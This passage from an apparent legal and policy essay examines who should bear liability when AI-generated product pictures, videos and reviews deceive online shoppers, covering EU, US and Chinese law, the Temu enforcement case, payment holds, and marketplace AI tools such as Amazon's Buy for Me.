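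The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person seek compensation from businesses in a set order, starting with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable, or if there is neither, the company that stored and dispatched the goods. A marketplace that had none of these roles can still be liable on two conditions. It must have presented the sale so that an average consumer would think that it, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. It must also have failed to name a responsible business in the EU, or whoever supplied the product, within a month of being asked.

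The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to other property and loss of personal data, but not the price of the defective product itself. American tort law has a similar limit. If the heated robe existed and set fire to a sofa, the buyer could claim for the burns and the sofa. A buyer who receives a fleece blanket instead has lost only the $40 price, which these rules do not cover.

### Joint liability in China

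Chinese law comes closer to making the marketplace pay for a bad purchase. Under Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a marketplace is jointly liable with a seller if it knows or should know that the seller's goods are unsafe, or that the seller is otherwise violating consumers' rights, and does not take necessary measures. The buyer can then claim the whole loss from the marketplace, which has to recover the money from the seller. Because the rule covers violations of consumers' rights as well as unsafe goods, it can apply to a misleading picture. Article 45 uses similar language for intellectual property, so it covers counterfeits.

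For goods that affect life or health, a marketplace that fails to check a seller's qualifications or protect consumers' safety bears "corresponding" liability, even if it did not know about the particular defect. Legislators argued over that word in 2018. An earlier draft made the marketplace jointly liable in these cases too, a later one made it liable only for what the seller could not pay, and the final wording lets courts decide the marketplace's share.

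Article 38 would have limited value in the robe case, because the marketplace has little reason to know about the deception until nearly all 220 buyers have ordered. If the marketplace then removed the listing promptly, most of those buyers could not hold it jointly liable.

Article 44 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law could help deceived buyers, who can claim from the marketplace if it cannot supply the seller's real name, address and valid contact details. The marketplace must also honour any more generous promise it has made. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require the marketplace to judge pictures. A marketplace that accepts a forged passport is liable to the buyer, while one that has identified the seller properly can refer the buyer to that person. But the buyer gains little if that person rented out their identity and has no money.

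### The EU's case against Temu

European regulators have concentrated on how marketplaces manage risk overall. Under the Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal goods, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The regulator examines the marketplace's system, not its response to each listing, so these requirements do not conflict with the ban on general monitoring duties.

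In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act for a poor risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own site (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A very high percentage of the chargers that testers bought there for the Commission failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and its payments to influencers might spread illegal goods. The fine was the largest under the Act until then (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). Temu has 130 million consumers in the EU, so the fine amounts to about €1.54 for each of them.

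In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must measure whether its precautions work and study how sellers manipulate its features to promote illegal listings. Temu has four months to deliver an interim assessment.

On 17 November the Commission added a preliminary finding on Temu's precautions. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports the Commission's findings that Temu demanded test reports for very few products and often didn't check them, didn't hire human moderators in proportion to the growth in listings, and left sellers able to keep trading through their other shops when it closed one. Temu can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide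 turnover.

The robe seller would exploit that last fault, so a remedy aimed at dangerous chargers could also hinder sellers of phantom products. The Commission's case has so far been about unsafe and non-compliant products, but it could go further, because a listing that misleads consumers is illegal content too. It could ask Temu to buy a random sample of goods and report how many match their pictures.

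The fine doesn't compensate anyone who bought a bad charger. A separate action by national consumer authorities deals with refunds. In the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), Temu promises to pay refunds within 14 days and to check reviews for fakes before publishing them. If it breaks these promises, it could be fined 4% or more of its turnover in the countries concerned. On 11 November the Commission had proposed a broader Digital Fairness Act to update EU consumer rules.

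Consumer groups want the same pressure on other companies. *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*, a statement from BEUC, the European consumer organisation whose 2024 complaint helped to start the case, identifies similar failures at SHEIN, AliExpress and Amazon. Proceedings against Temu began in October 2024 and are still open more than two years later. The threat of a large fine may change how a big marketplace behaves, but the proceedings are far too slow to stop a shop that trades for three weeks.

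### Holding the money and refunding buyers

A payout hold keeps the buyer's money from the seller until delivery is confirmed or a set time has passed. Taobao built much of its early business on payout holds, using its payment service, Alipay, to hold the money until the buyer confirmed receipt or a deadline passed. Amazon generally holds a seller's money until seven days after delivery.

The length of the hold matters a great deal in the robe case. Suppose the marketplace removes the listing on day 22, after the first complaint.

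| When the marketplace pays the seller | Already paid out on day 22 | Still available for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the order | $8,800 | Nothing |
| On delivery | About $800 | About $8,000 |
| Seven days after delivery | Nothing | $8,800 |

Under the longest hold, the seller has spent about $2,200 on blankets and postage and received nothing. The same listing made a profit of about $6,600 when the marketplace paid the seller immediately. The hold works even if the marketplace doesn't recognise the picture as false, and whether or not the seller's passport was genuine.

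The hold costs honest sellers money. A shop that sells ten $40 robes a day and delivers in three days would always have about $4,000 on hold. Borrowing that sum at 10% a year would cost $400, or about 0.3% of annual sales. With three-week delivery, the sum rises to $11,200 and the cost to about 0.8%. Some small sellers cannot borrow at 10%, or need the money to buy more stock. A marketplace could release the money earlier to sellers with a long record of satisfied buyers, though a fraudster could first build such a record by selling cheap goods.

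Holds also depend on buyers noticing the deception. A buyer who receives a blanket will usually complain within a week, but one who believes an invented seller's story may never find a reason to. A hold therefore works best against phantom products, fairly well against crude embellishment and poorly against invented sellers.

Under refund guarantees such as eBay's refund policy and Amazon's A-to-z Guarantee, the marketplace refunds buyers even if the seller has already been paid. But buyers have to file a claim. If only a third of the robe buyers did, about 73 of them would recover $2,920, and the other buyers would not get back the remaining $5,880. A better rule would make the marketplace refund every buyer of a listing once it had established that the listing was false, unless the buyer chose to keep the goods. This costs the marketplace much less if it has not yet paid the seller. Singapore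 has also tried to require protected payments, but waived the rule.

Older research on counterfeits gives evidence that money is a good place to intervene. McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed online sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years. The sellers advertised through spam and search results and depended on card payments, which required an account at a willing bank. The researchers bought from the sellers to see which banks handled the money. Brand owners were doing the same, and used the results to complain to card networks such as Visa, which put pressure on the banks.

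The pressure worked when brand owners kept it up. Banks closed accounts, and sellers struggled to replace them, though they could easily replace websites and advertisements. Some software operations stopped trading. Others changed banks or began turning away customers who might be investigators, which also lost them sales. The researchers did not assign sellers to treatment and control groups, so some of the decline may have had other causes, and the evidence is from 2012. But the method suits marketplaces well, since a marketplace already controls the payment and does not have to find the seller's bank. It suits the robe badly in one respect, because it relied on brand owners to make test purchases and report the results. For a robe without a brand, a public authority or the marketplace itself would have to do that work.

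In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would let a bank that has refunded a fraud victim recover the money from an online platform, if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and had not removed it. This is again liability after notice, but banks have more legal expertise than buyers and a good reason to send the notices. The agreement's best-known refund duty covers fraud in which someone impersonates the customer's bank. A buyer of a nonexistent robe might therefore have no right to a refund from the bank, and the bank would then have nothing to recover from the platform.

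### The risk to honest sellers

The most serious objection to all these duties is that marketplaces afraid of liability will remove honest listings. Schruers told senators that even well-meaning people misuse notice systems because they don't know what they are doing.

The best evidence on mistaken removal requests comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million requests, most of which concerned links in Google's search results. They found that 4.2% of the requests targeted material that did not match the work in question, and that 28.4% were of doubtful validity. These rates do not carry over to marketplaces, because most of the requests were automated complaints about files rather than goods. They do show that people who send notices in bulk make many mistakes when they face no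 penalty for them.

Screening before publication could block more honest listings than deceptive ones, because deceptive listings are presumably a small minority. If 1% of a million new listings are deceptive, software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would stop 9,000 deceptive listings and 19,800 honest ones. Having a person check every flagged listing would require 28,800 reviews, and reviewers may be no better than the software at judging a convincing product picture.

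Concern about wrongful removal also has political support. In July 2026 Representative Becca Balint introduced the *Online Sellers’ Bill of Rights Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, says in *The Online Sellers’ Bill of Rights Has a Counterfeiter Problem* that the bill's findings describe small businesses that depend on dominant marketplaces without enough transparency or due process. It argues that the bill would help counterfeiters. Both concerns are reasonable, and a screening law that ignored sellers' rights would make Balint's bill more necessary. European law already requires marketplaces to give reasons when they remove a listing and, unless they are small, to handle the seller's complaint free of charge.

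A marketplace that must compensate buyers can remove fewer honest sellers if it holds payments until parcels arrive. Suppose that it keeps $6 from each $40 robe and has already sent the seller the other $34. Refunding the buyer then costs it $34, while an honest sale earns it $6. It would do better to remove any listing it thought more than 15% likely to be false, even though 85% of listings at that threshold would be honest. If it still had the whole $40, a refund would cost it only the commission, and it could leave a doubtful listing up until the first parcels arrived. An honest seller under suspicion would then wait a few weeks for the money, which would harm them much less than losing the shop in December.

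## The case for making providers of AI generators share responsibility

People who want generator providers to share responsibility argue that these companies removed the cost, skill and risk that used to limit fake listings, and that they profit from this. To advertise a robe that didn't exist, a seller once had to photograph some other robe or steal a picture from a real shop. Stealing a picture was free but risked a copyright notice from the photographer or the shop. A generator gives the seller a dozen new pictures in minutes, and no one has a reason to claim them.

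Supporters also argue that a few providers can act for thousands of marketplaces. If a provider marks its pictures or closes a fraudster's account, it affects every site where the seller might post. Provider responsibility matters most when a sale involves no marketplace, as with Tia Evans's four robes. A duty on the company whose tool made the ads might have covered that purchase.

### Shared liability for deepfake scams

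In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, the British legal scholars Lui and Miglionico examine investment fraud that uses faked video or audio of real people. They argue that the person who made the fake, the developer of the software and the social media service that carried it should share liability. The maker is often anonymous and abroad, so a victim who can sue only that person usually recovers nothing.

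Lui and Miglionico propose that developers should need a licence before releasing their software. Developers would also have to manage the risk of misuse, for example by having experts attack the model to find its weaknesses, or by checking that people whose faces or voices a user uploads have consented. Those who failed to manage this risk would be negligent, and failing to use techniques that trace altered content would be treated as gross negligence.

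Lui and Miglionico give an example in which blame would be hard to divide. In June 2024 scammers streamed a fake video of Elon Musk on YouTube and collected $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours. They also took over channels with many subscribers, rebranded them to look like Tesla's, and used a QR code to move viewers away from the site's moderators. A court would have to decide how much of the loss was due to the video. Lui and Miglionico concede that apportioning fault is difficult, that victims would carry a heavy burden of proof, and that people might bring many more claims if they could sue several parties.

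Each robe buyer's claim would also be small. If a court held the generator provider responsible for 10% of the $8,800 that the 220 buyers lost, each could claim $4 from it. Such claims would be worth bringing only through a regulator or a group action.

Some of the proposed safeguards don't suit goods. A developer can ask for proof of consent to use a person's face, but an image of an invented robe shows no one who could consent. A licensing authority would test whether the software was safe and reliable, and a generator that produces attractive, realistic images of clothes would pass.

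### Inducement and tools built for infringement

Since *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright owner who wants to hold a company liable for its users' infringement must show that the company induced it or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), two California judges have applied this test. Both ruled before hearing evidence, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

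In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts that downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building language models, which had many lawful uses. In May 2026 the judge considered the scripts separately from the toolkit, found that they plausibly had no lawful use, and let the claim proceed.

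In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that X, formerly Twitter, had ignored more than 100 notices about copied images. The judge let the claims proceed in March 2026 because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This ruling is harder to reconcile with *Cox*, and an appeal court might reject it.

The provider of a general image generator should win under either test, since most of the tool's uses are plainly lawful. *Nazemian* suggests that a court might still judge one feature by itself, such as a template that puts a luxury brand's logo on a plain bag. A provider that advertised its tool as a way to fool brand owners would risk a finding of inducement.

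None of this helps the buyer of a robe whose pictures copy no photograph or trademark, because nobody has infringed anything. That buyer would have to prove that the provider aided a fraud. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorist content, the Supreme Court explained that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Supplying a picture of a robe to an unknown customer falls far short of that standard.

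However, generator providers may have weaker immunity than marketplaces. Lui and Miglionico state that Section 230 does not protect the output of generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but their reading seems more likely to be right because the provider's own model produces the picture. Without immunity, a provider would have to show that it had done nothing wrong, whereas a marketplace can often have the claim dismissed without doing so.

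### Supplying the means of deception

The FTC can use a legal theory that doesn't require a copied brand. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and courts have long held that a company also violates it by giving others the means to deceive the public. Lawyers call this supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception.

In September 2024 the FTC applied the theory to Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Users could get a detailed, genuine-sounding product review from it with little effort. According to the complaint, some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC also argued that the service was unfair to consumers.

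Rytr settled without admitting liability. The FTC's December 2024 order banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing customer reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr also had to keep records and report to the agency, according to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025). Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a month later.

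On 22 December 2025 the FTC withdrew the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable and explains why Rytr fitted none. The last column of the table applies the same tests to a general image generator.

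| A supplier can be liable if it | Why the FTC found that Rytr did not fit | The generator that drew the robe |
|---|---|---|
| Gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Rytr's customers might have used its tool to make such material, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr had made any | Arguable, but the picture deceives only if the seller ships something else |
| Sells an inherently deceptive product | The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit | Does not fit, because most product pictures have an honest purpose |
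| Knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its users were deceiving anyone, or that they had published the reviews | Fits only if the provider has had a credible warning about that customer |

Ferguson had argued in dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers. That comparison overlooks the fact that a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, while Rytr's records showed how many reviews each user had produced. But the FTC was right that the complaint had a serious gap, because it did not identify any false review that anyone had posted.

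The theory remains available after the withdrawal, though the present commissioners seem unlikely to look for a case that would use it. The FTC objected to condemning a service, in the words of its consumer protection director, ["simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner"]. A provider would be in a much weaker position if it kept supplying pictures to a seller after a marketplace had sent the provider proof of the seller's fraud.

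### Product liability for software

Lui and Miglionico also rely on product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its rules cover developers. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A developer cannot reduce its liability on the grounds that an outsider's act contributed to the harm. Lui and Miglionico conclude that makers of deepfake software would be accountable for victims' losses.

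That conclusion goes too far for buyers of goods, because the directive does not cover a lost purchase price. Lui and Miglionico acknowledge the directive's limits where the harm is financial.

The buyer would also have to show that the software was defective, but a generator that draws a convincing robe on request has worked as intended. Lui and Miglionico make much the same distinction when they discuss British law. They assign faulty AI output to negligence and product liability, and deliberate misuse, which includes fake robe listings, to criminal law and content moderation.

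American courts have also begun to apply product liability to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the death of a teenager. But the same limit would generally apply in American courts to a buyer who has lost only the price of a robe.

### The NO FAKES Act as a model

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, offers a more precise way to separate ordinary tools from those made for wrongdoing. It would give everyone a property right in their own voice and appearance and protect that right against "digital replicas", which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person.

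The bill would reach anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also reach anyone who distributes a tool that meets at least one of three tests:

- It is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- The company markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

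Congress used a similar structure in 1998 to ban tools that break the copy protection on films and music, so American courts have experience with such tests. The new tests are narrow. An app that can imitate any voice a user uploads might not meet them, because its maker did not design it around specific, identified people.

A safe harbour would protect the maker of a tool that meets none of the three tests from direct and indirect liability for unauthorised replicas that users make with it. Online services would have a separate safe harbour based on notice and takedown. A marketplace could qualify by registering an agent to receive notices, acting on them and expelling repeat violators in appropriate circumstances.

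As introduced in May 2026, the bill set damages for most companies that distribute a tool at $25,000 per tool, or the victim's actual losses plus the company's profits if that was more. Each knowingly false notice also carried a $25,000 penalty. Labelling a replica as AI-made would not be a defence. The bill counted as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so online services could not have used that section to block claims. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) identifies a new right to contest a removal as the most significant change from earlier versions, which open internet groups had criticised.

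The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, according to Eileen McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). This was apparently the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn had co-sponsored.

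Even if Congress passed it, the bill would do little about most deceptive listings, because it protects people's likenesses, not goods. It would apply if the robe ad showed an unauthorised replica of a film star, but not to the robe itself or to an invented craftsman who resembles no real person. The three tests are still useful, because a legislator could replace "unauthorised replicas" with fake reviews or fake sellers and keep the rest.

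### Who must mark AI-made pictures

The EU, California and China already impose a more modest duty on generator providers, who must attach a provenance mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that lets software recognise AI-made content. The three laws differ on who must then tell the buyer that the content is AI-made.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
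|---|---|---|---|
| Who must add a machine-readable mark | Providers of systems that make text, images, audio or video | Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users | Providers of AI generation services |
| Who must show people a label | Businesses that use AI to make realistic fakes | Nobody, though providers must offer users a visible label | Providers, if the content could mislead the public; people who post AI content must declare it |
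| What sites carrying the content must do | Nothing under this Act | From 2027, large social media, file-sharing, messaging and search services must show available provenance data | Check for marks and label the content as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected |
| In force since | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

The later European date comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the law gave providers of generators already on the market four more months to add marks. Providers must also offer a way to detect the marks, so that anyone who sees a picture can check it.

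The European rules matter for shopping mainly because the European Commission counts some AI-made product pictures as "deep fakes". Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include pictures that could mislead people about a product's appearance, characteristics or use. The product doesn't have to exist, as long as it plausibly could. The definition would cover the velvet robe, a dress that looks better than the one in the parcel, and a realistic portrait of an invented craftsman. It excludes changes that have little effect on what a buyer believes, such as colour correction or a new background behind a real car.

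A seller who uses AI to make such a picture must label it visibly and can't rely on the generator's hidden mark. The duty also covers sellers outside the EU who direct their listings at buyers there. It doesn't cover fake written reviews, because the visible label for text is required only for publications on matters of public interest. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

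The fines are much better suited to deterring large providers than small fraudsters. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is whichever is lower. If the robe seller's total turnover in the previous financial year had been $8,800, the maximum fine for leaving off the label would be $264. A fine that small would not deter such sellers, though consumer protection law allows other penalties.

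Under the AI Act, a marketplace that only displays sellers' pictures has no duty to label them, though the Commission encourages such services to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. California's law doesn't name marketplaces among the services that must show provenance data. China comes closest to getting the generator's mark to the buyer, since it requires services that distribute content to look for the mark and act on it.

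All this helps only if the mark survives copying and editing. A buyer who sees the label also learns only that AI made the picture, not whether the robe exists. Lui and Miglionico cite experiments in which general warnings about fake videos made people distrust real ones without helping them spot fakes. Shoppers might react the same way to labelled product pictures, and honest sellers who used AI openly would then lose sales.

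### What a generator provider cannot see

Opponents of shared responsibility argue that a provider cannot tell from the request alone whether a user intends fraud. A request for "a woman in a red velvet robe by a Christmas tree" could come from a fashion designer with a sample to show investors, a shop with 500 red robes in stock, a novelist who needs a cover, or the seller with the fleece blankets. The picture becomes part of a fraud only when the seller ships something else weeks later, which the provider does not see.

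A provider could refuse to generate any realistic product pictures, but that would deny them to every honest user because of a few frauds. It could ask users to promise that their goods exist, but fraudulent sellers would lie. Either rule would also fall hardest on small shops, which use cheap AI pictures because they can't afford a photographer.

Some requests reveal the user's likely purpose. A user who asks for forty "customer photos" of one robe in forty different living rooms, all apparently taken with old phones, probably intends to deceive shoppers. A provider can reasonably act on such patterns, although a fraudster can make them harder to spot by spreading the requests over several tools.

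Open-weight models present a bigger difficulty because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, where no company sees the requests, keeps an account record or can stop the seller. The seller can also switch off any marking software that comes with the model. Making a picture of a robe doesn't require the newest model, and a downloaded model that is good enough today will still work in five years.

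European law requires providers of complete open-source generators to mark their output, but the Commission exempts those who release only a model or another component. A seller who assembles a generator from such a model may legally become its provider and have to mark the pictures, but a fraudster will ignore that duty. California has gone further. From 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly host systems that do not add the required marks to their output, though copies already in circulation will remain.

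Image generators are also much easier to replace than the banks that sellers of counterfeit medicines and software relied on. A seller who loses access to one generator can switch to another the same day. Shared responsibility would therefore do less to stop determined fraudsters than its supporters suggest. It might still stop careless ones, who use whichever tool is easiest, but nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

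### Duties that fit a general tool

These objections are strong against any rule that makes a provider judge its users' intentions, but much weaker against duties that don't.

Providers can, for example, automatically mark every picture as AI-generated without knowing whether the product shown exists, and the law in the EU, California and China already requires this. The main gap is that most marketplaces have no legal duty to check for these marks.

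Providers can also act on reports. By day 22 in the robe case, the marketplace has the seller's picture and a buyer's photograph of a fleece blanket. If it sent both to the provider, the provider could use the mark to find the account that made the picture. It could then check whether the seller is preparing a second shop and suspend the account. Reports should have to include evidence about the goods. A penalty for false reports, like the one in the NO FAKES bill, would discourage sellers from filing them against honest rivals.

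To act on reports, a provider needs to know which account made a marked picture and, for paid services, which payment method it used. It doesn't need to keep the picture itself or publish anyone's name. Keeping these records for six months would allow more than enough time for a slow delivery and a late complaint. China already requires providers to keep logs for at least that long when they give a user a copy without a visible label. The European rules do not require such records, since the Commission says providers need not keep a full history of where content came from.

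These records would be most useful if the same account had made pictures for several shops. A regulator with a court order could use them to link seven shops that had registered with the marketplace under seven different names. To protect honest users, the provider should disclose identities only through such a legal process. Free tools that require no account would remain a weakness, as would stolen payment cards.

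A provider that marks its output, responds to credible reports and keeps records could reasonably have a safe harbour against claims by buyers. If it ignores repeated proof that a customer is deceiving people, it should lose that protection for what the customer does next. This would be close to the FTC's test of whether a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will deceive people.

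### Tools sold for fake shops or reviews

A company that sells a tool for deceiving buyers has no comparable claim to protection. The tests in the NO FAKES bill would be easy to adapt to such tools. A provider would be liable if it designed its product primarily to produce fake reviews, customer photographs or seller histories, if the product had little other commercial use, or if the provider promoted it for that purpose. A similar rule on forged identity documents would have an obvious target in OnlyFake.

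Such a provider should be jointly liable for buyers' losses, because those losses are the foreseeable result of what it sells. The evidence would also be easier to collect than in a case against the provider of a general tool. An investigator could buy a subscription, save the advertisements and record what the product makes.

Rytr is a difficult case because its main product was a general writing assistant, and reviews were one of its uses. The product as a whole would escape all three tests, but the review feature might not if it were judged on its own, like the scripts in *Nazemian*. A sensible distinction would depend on where the facts in the review come from. A feature that asks customers what they bought and what happened, then edits their answers, helps them write an honest review. A feature that takes only a product's name and invents an account of two weeks' satisfied use produces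 a review that is false for almost anyone who posts it as their own experience.

Sellers of these tools would probably respond by changing their advertising, for example by offering "authentic-looking customer content" instead of fake reviews. A court could then look at the tool's design. The seller would find it hard to explain why honest shops need a tool that removes provenance marks, or one that adds the blur and bad lighting of a phone photo to pictures of customers who don't exist. China's labelling measures already forbid supplying tools for maliciously removing or forging labels.

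Many of these companies may be as hard to find as the sellers they serve, and a judgment against an anonymous website is worth little. But app stores, search engines and card companies can cut off a purpose-built tool with almost no effect on honest users.

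## Listings that the marketplace's own AI writes

Amazon, eBay, Shopee and TikTok Shop all have AI tools that write, illustrate or film product listings. On these sites the marketplace is also the generator provider, so the provider is far easier to find than an anonymous seller of fake-review software. The company also knows more than a separate marketplace or generator provider would, because it can see the seller's request, the tool's output, the buyers' complaints and the returns.

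Marketplaces defend themselves mainly by arguing that they only host what sellers post, but that argument gets weaker as their own software supplies more of the listing. Amazon's *Use our AI-powered Video Generator for sponsored ads* announces a free tool that turns the information on a product page into a video advertisement within minutes. The seller starts that tool and can edit the text. But other sellers have found that AI had added material to their listings, or created whole listings for their goods, without their request.

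### Listings and pictures that sellers did not request

Amazon's Buy for Me lets shoppers order goods from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. Amazon copies product information from a shop's site into its own listing, and when a shopper orders, an AI agent places the order on the shop's site. The tool launched in April 2025 with about 65,000 items and had more than 500,000 by January 2026.

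Around Christmas 2025, small shops that had never sold on Amazon began to notice orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business in Virginia, was pleased until customers complained. One shopper expected a softball-sized stress ball, which the shop doesn't sell, and received the smaller one it does sell. The shop had filled the order as it arrived, but customers demanded refunds from the shop, according to The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026). Some other retailers found wholesale prices on the listings.

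Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that Angie Chua, who owns a stationery brand in California, found one of its vinyl stickers listed on Amazon with a photograph of a pair of trousers. Customers also ordered products that Chua had removed from the brand's site. After Amazon said it had taken the listings down, fragments of them remained, with jumbled titles made from Chua's search keywords.

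Amazon replied that it was still testing the programme, that feedback had been positive, and that businesses could leave at any time by email. One jewellery maker asked to leave on a Saturday, and the listings were gone by Tuesday. Amazon didn't explain why it had not told the shops beforehand. It tells merchants that it takes product information from their own sites but may modify it for display. It also says it does not generate AI images of a brand's products, so its software may have attached an existing photograph of trousers to the wrong item. By 6 January, 187 merchants had completed Chua's survey. Their answers show that many shops were taken by surprise, but because they volunteered after Chua's video about the problem spread on Instagram, the survey can't be used to estimate how many of the 500,000 listings contained errors.

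The evidence about eBay is thinner. *eBay Quietly Tests AI Fashion Models, Inserts Altered Images Into Seller Listings*, by the e-commerce blogger Morton, relies on posts by two sellers and quotes no reply from eBay. Both sellers found AI-generated pictures in their listings that they had not added. One picture showed an artificial model wearing the seller's garment, but the software had changed the collar and made up sleeve details that the original photograph did not show. eBay did put a large AI label on the picture. Morton adds that eBay shows some buyers AI-written summaries and highlights, which sellers cannot switch off.

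In March 2026, a novelist in Singapore found an AI-generated video on the Shopee page for *Ghost Hunters of Geylang*, a horror novel for teenagers that deals with danger and trauma. An artificial presenter described the book as a cheerful adventure about children catching ghosts. The video also showed invented inside pages and replaced the sword on the cover with another object. The novelist said Shopee had never asked for permission, and the publisher reported the video. On 20 August the novelist found a different AI video, with garbled subtitles, in its place. That video was gone on the evening of 25 August, according to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *人工智能宣传视频乱推销小说 作家忧误导读者砸自身招牌* (2026). Five or six writers had reported similar problems to publishers.

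The Straits Times' *Fake AI ads are ruining the online shopping experience* (2026), a September column, mentions what is probably the same novel, along with calendars that videos on Shopee and TikTok Shop showed at wildly wrong sizes. The source of these videos is less certain than in the Amazon and eBay cases. Shopee's own software may have made them, but Shopee also pays commission to people who post product videos. TikTok Shop has a similar mixture. Its AI Video Maker generates clips for sellers, and its rules allow fully artificial videos if they are labelled and make no false claims, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026). TikTok's automated advertising system then selects which clips to spread. 凤凰网's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026) describes artificial presenters whose pressure washers and pet brushes finish a job in seconds, in physically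 impossible ways.

Shopee has a rule against such videos. Its May guidelines (Shopee, 2026) require AI content on its video service to match the real product, and forbid changes to the product's size, shape or design. The listed penalties include deleting videos, withholding commissions and blocking accounts. These can discipline a person who earns commission, but they have no obvious use if Shopee's own software made the video.

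### Who created the false statement

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and a company that is responsible even in part for creating or developing the information counts as one of its providers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork, because that edit creates the libel.

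Courts have only begun to apply Section 230 to generative tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook ads that used his likeness to promote scams. A California judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because it was not yet clear whether Meta's advertising tools were neutral or had contributed to the content of the ads.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had made up an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters and told a journalist that it appeared in a lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under defamation law, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it made mistakes, and the journalist soon worked out that the accusation was false. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, and neither did Character.AI when it asked the Florida court to dismiss the chatbot case. Their lawyers may have doubted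 that the immunity would cover a model's own words. The reasoning in *Walters* would do little to help a marketplace, since a shopper expects a product page to describe the product and usually has nothing to check it against.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability only for information that a user provided. Its preamble rules out protection for information that the host provides itself or develops under its own editorial responsibility. Even when a seller provides the information, the host can lose protection by playing an active role, which under *L'Oréal v. eBay* includes helping to optimise how an offer is presented.

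Marketplaces can cite a later judgment, *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the Court of Justice held that YouTube did not acquire specific knowledge of illegal uploads merely by indexing videos automatically, offering a search function and recommending videos to users. A marketplace could argue that its writing tool is just as automatic. But a tool that composes the offer does much more than YouTube's software, which sorted videos that other people had finished.

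### The seller types false facts and the tool polishes them

Suppose the robe seller, who plans to ship fleece blankets, types "heated velvet robe, machine washable", and the marketplace's tool turns this into three lively paragraphs. The seller made the false statement, because those five words already contained every claim that matters to the buyer.

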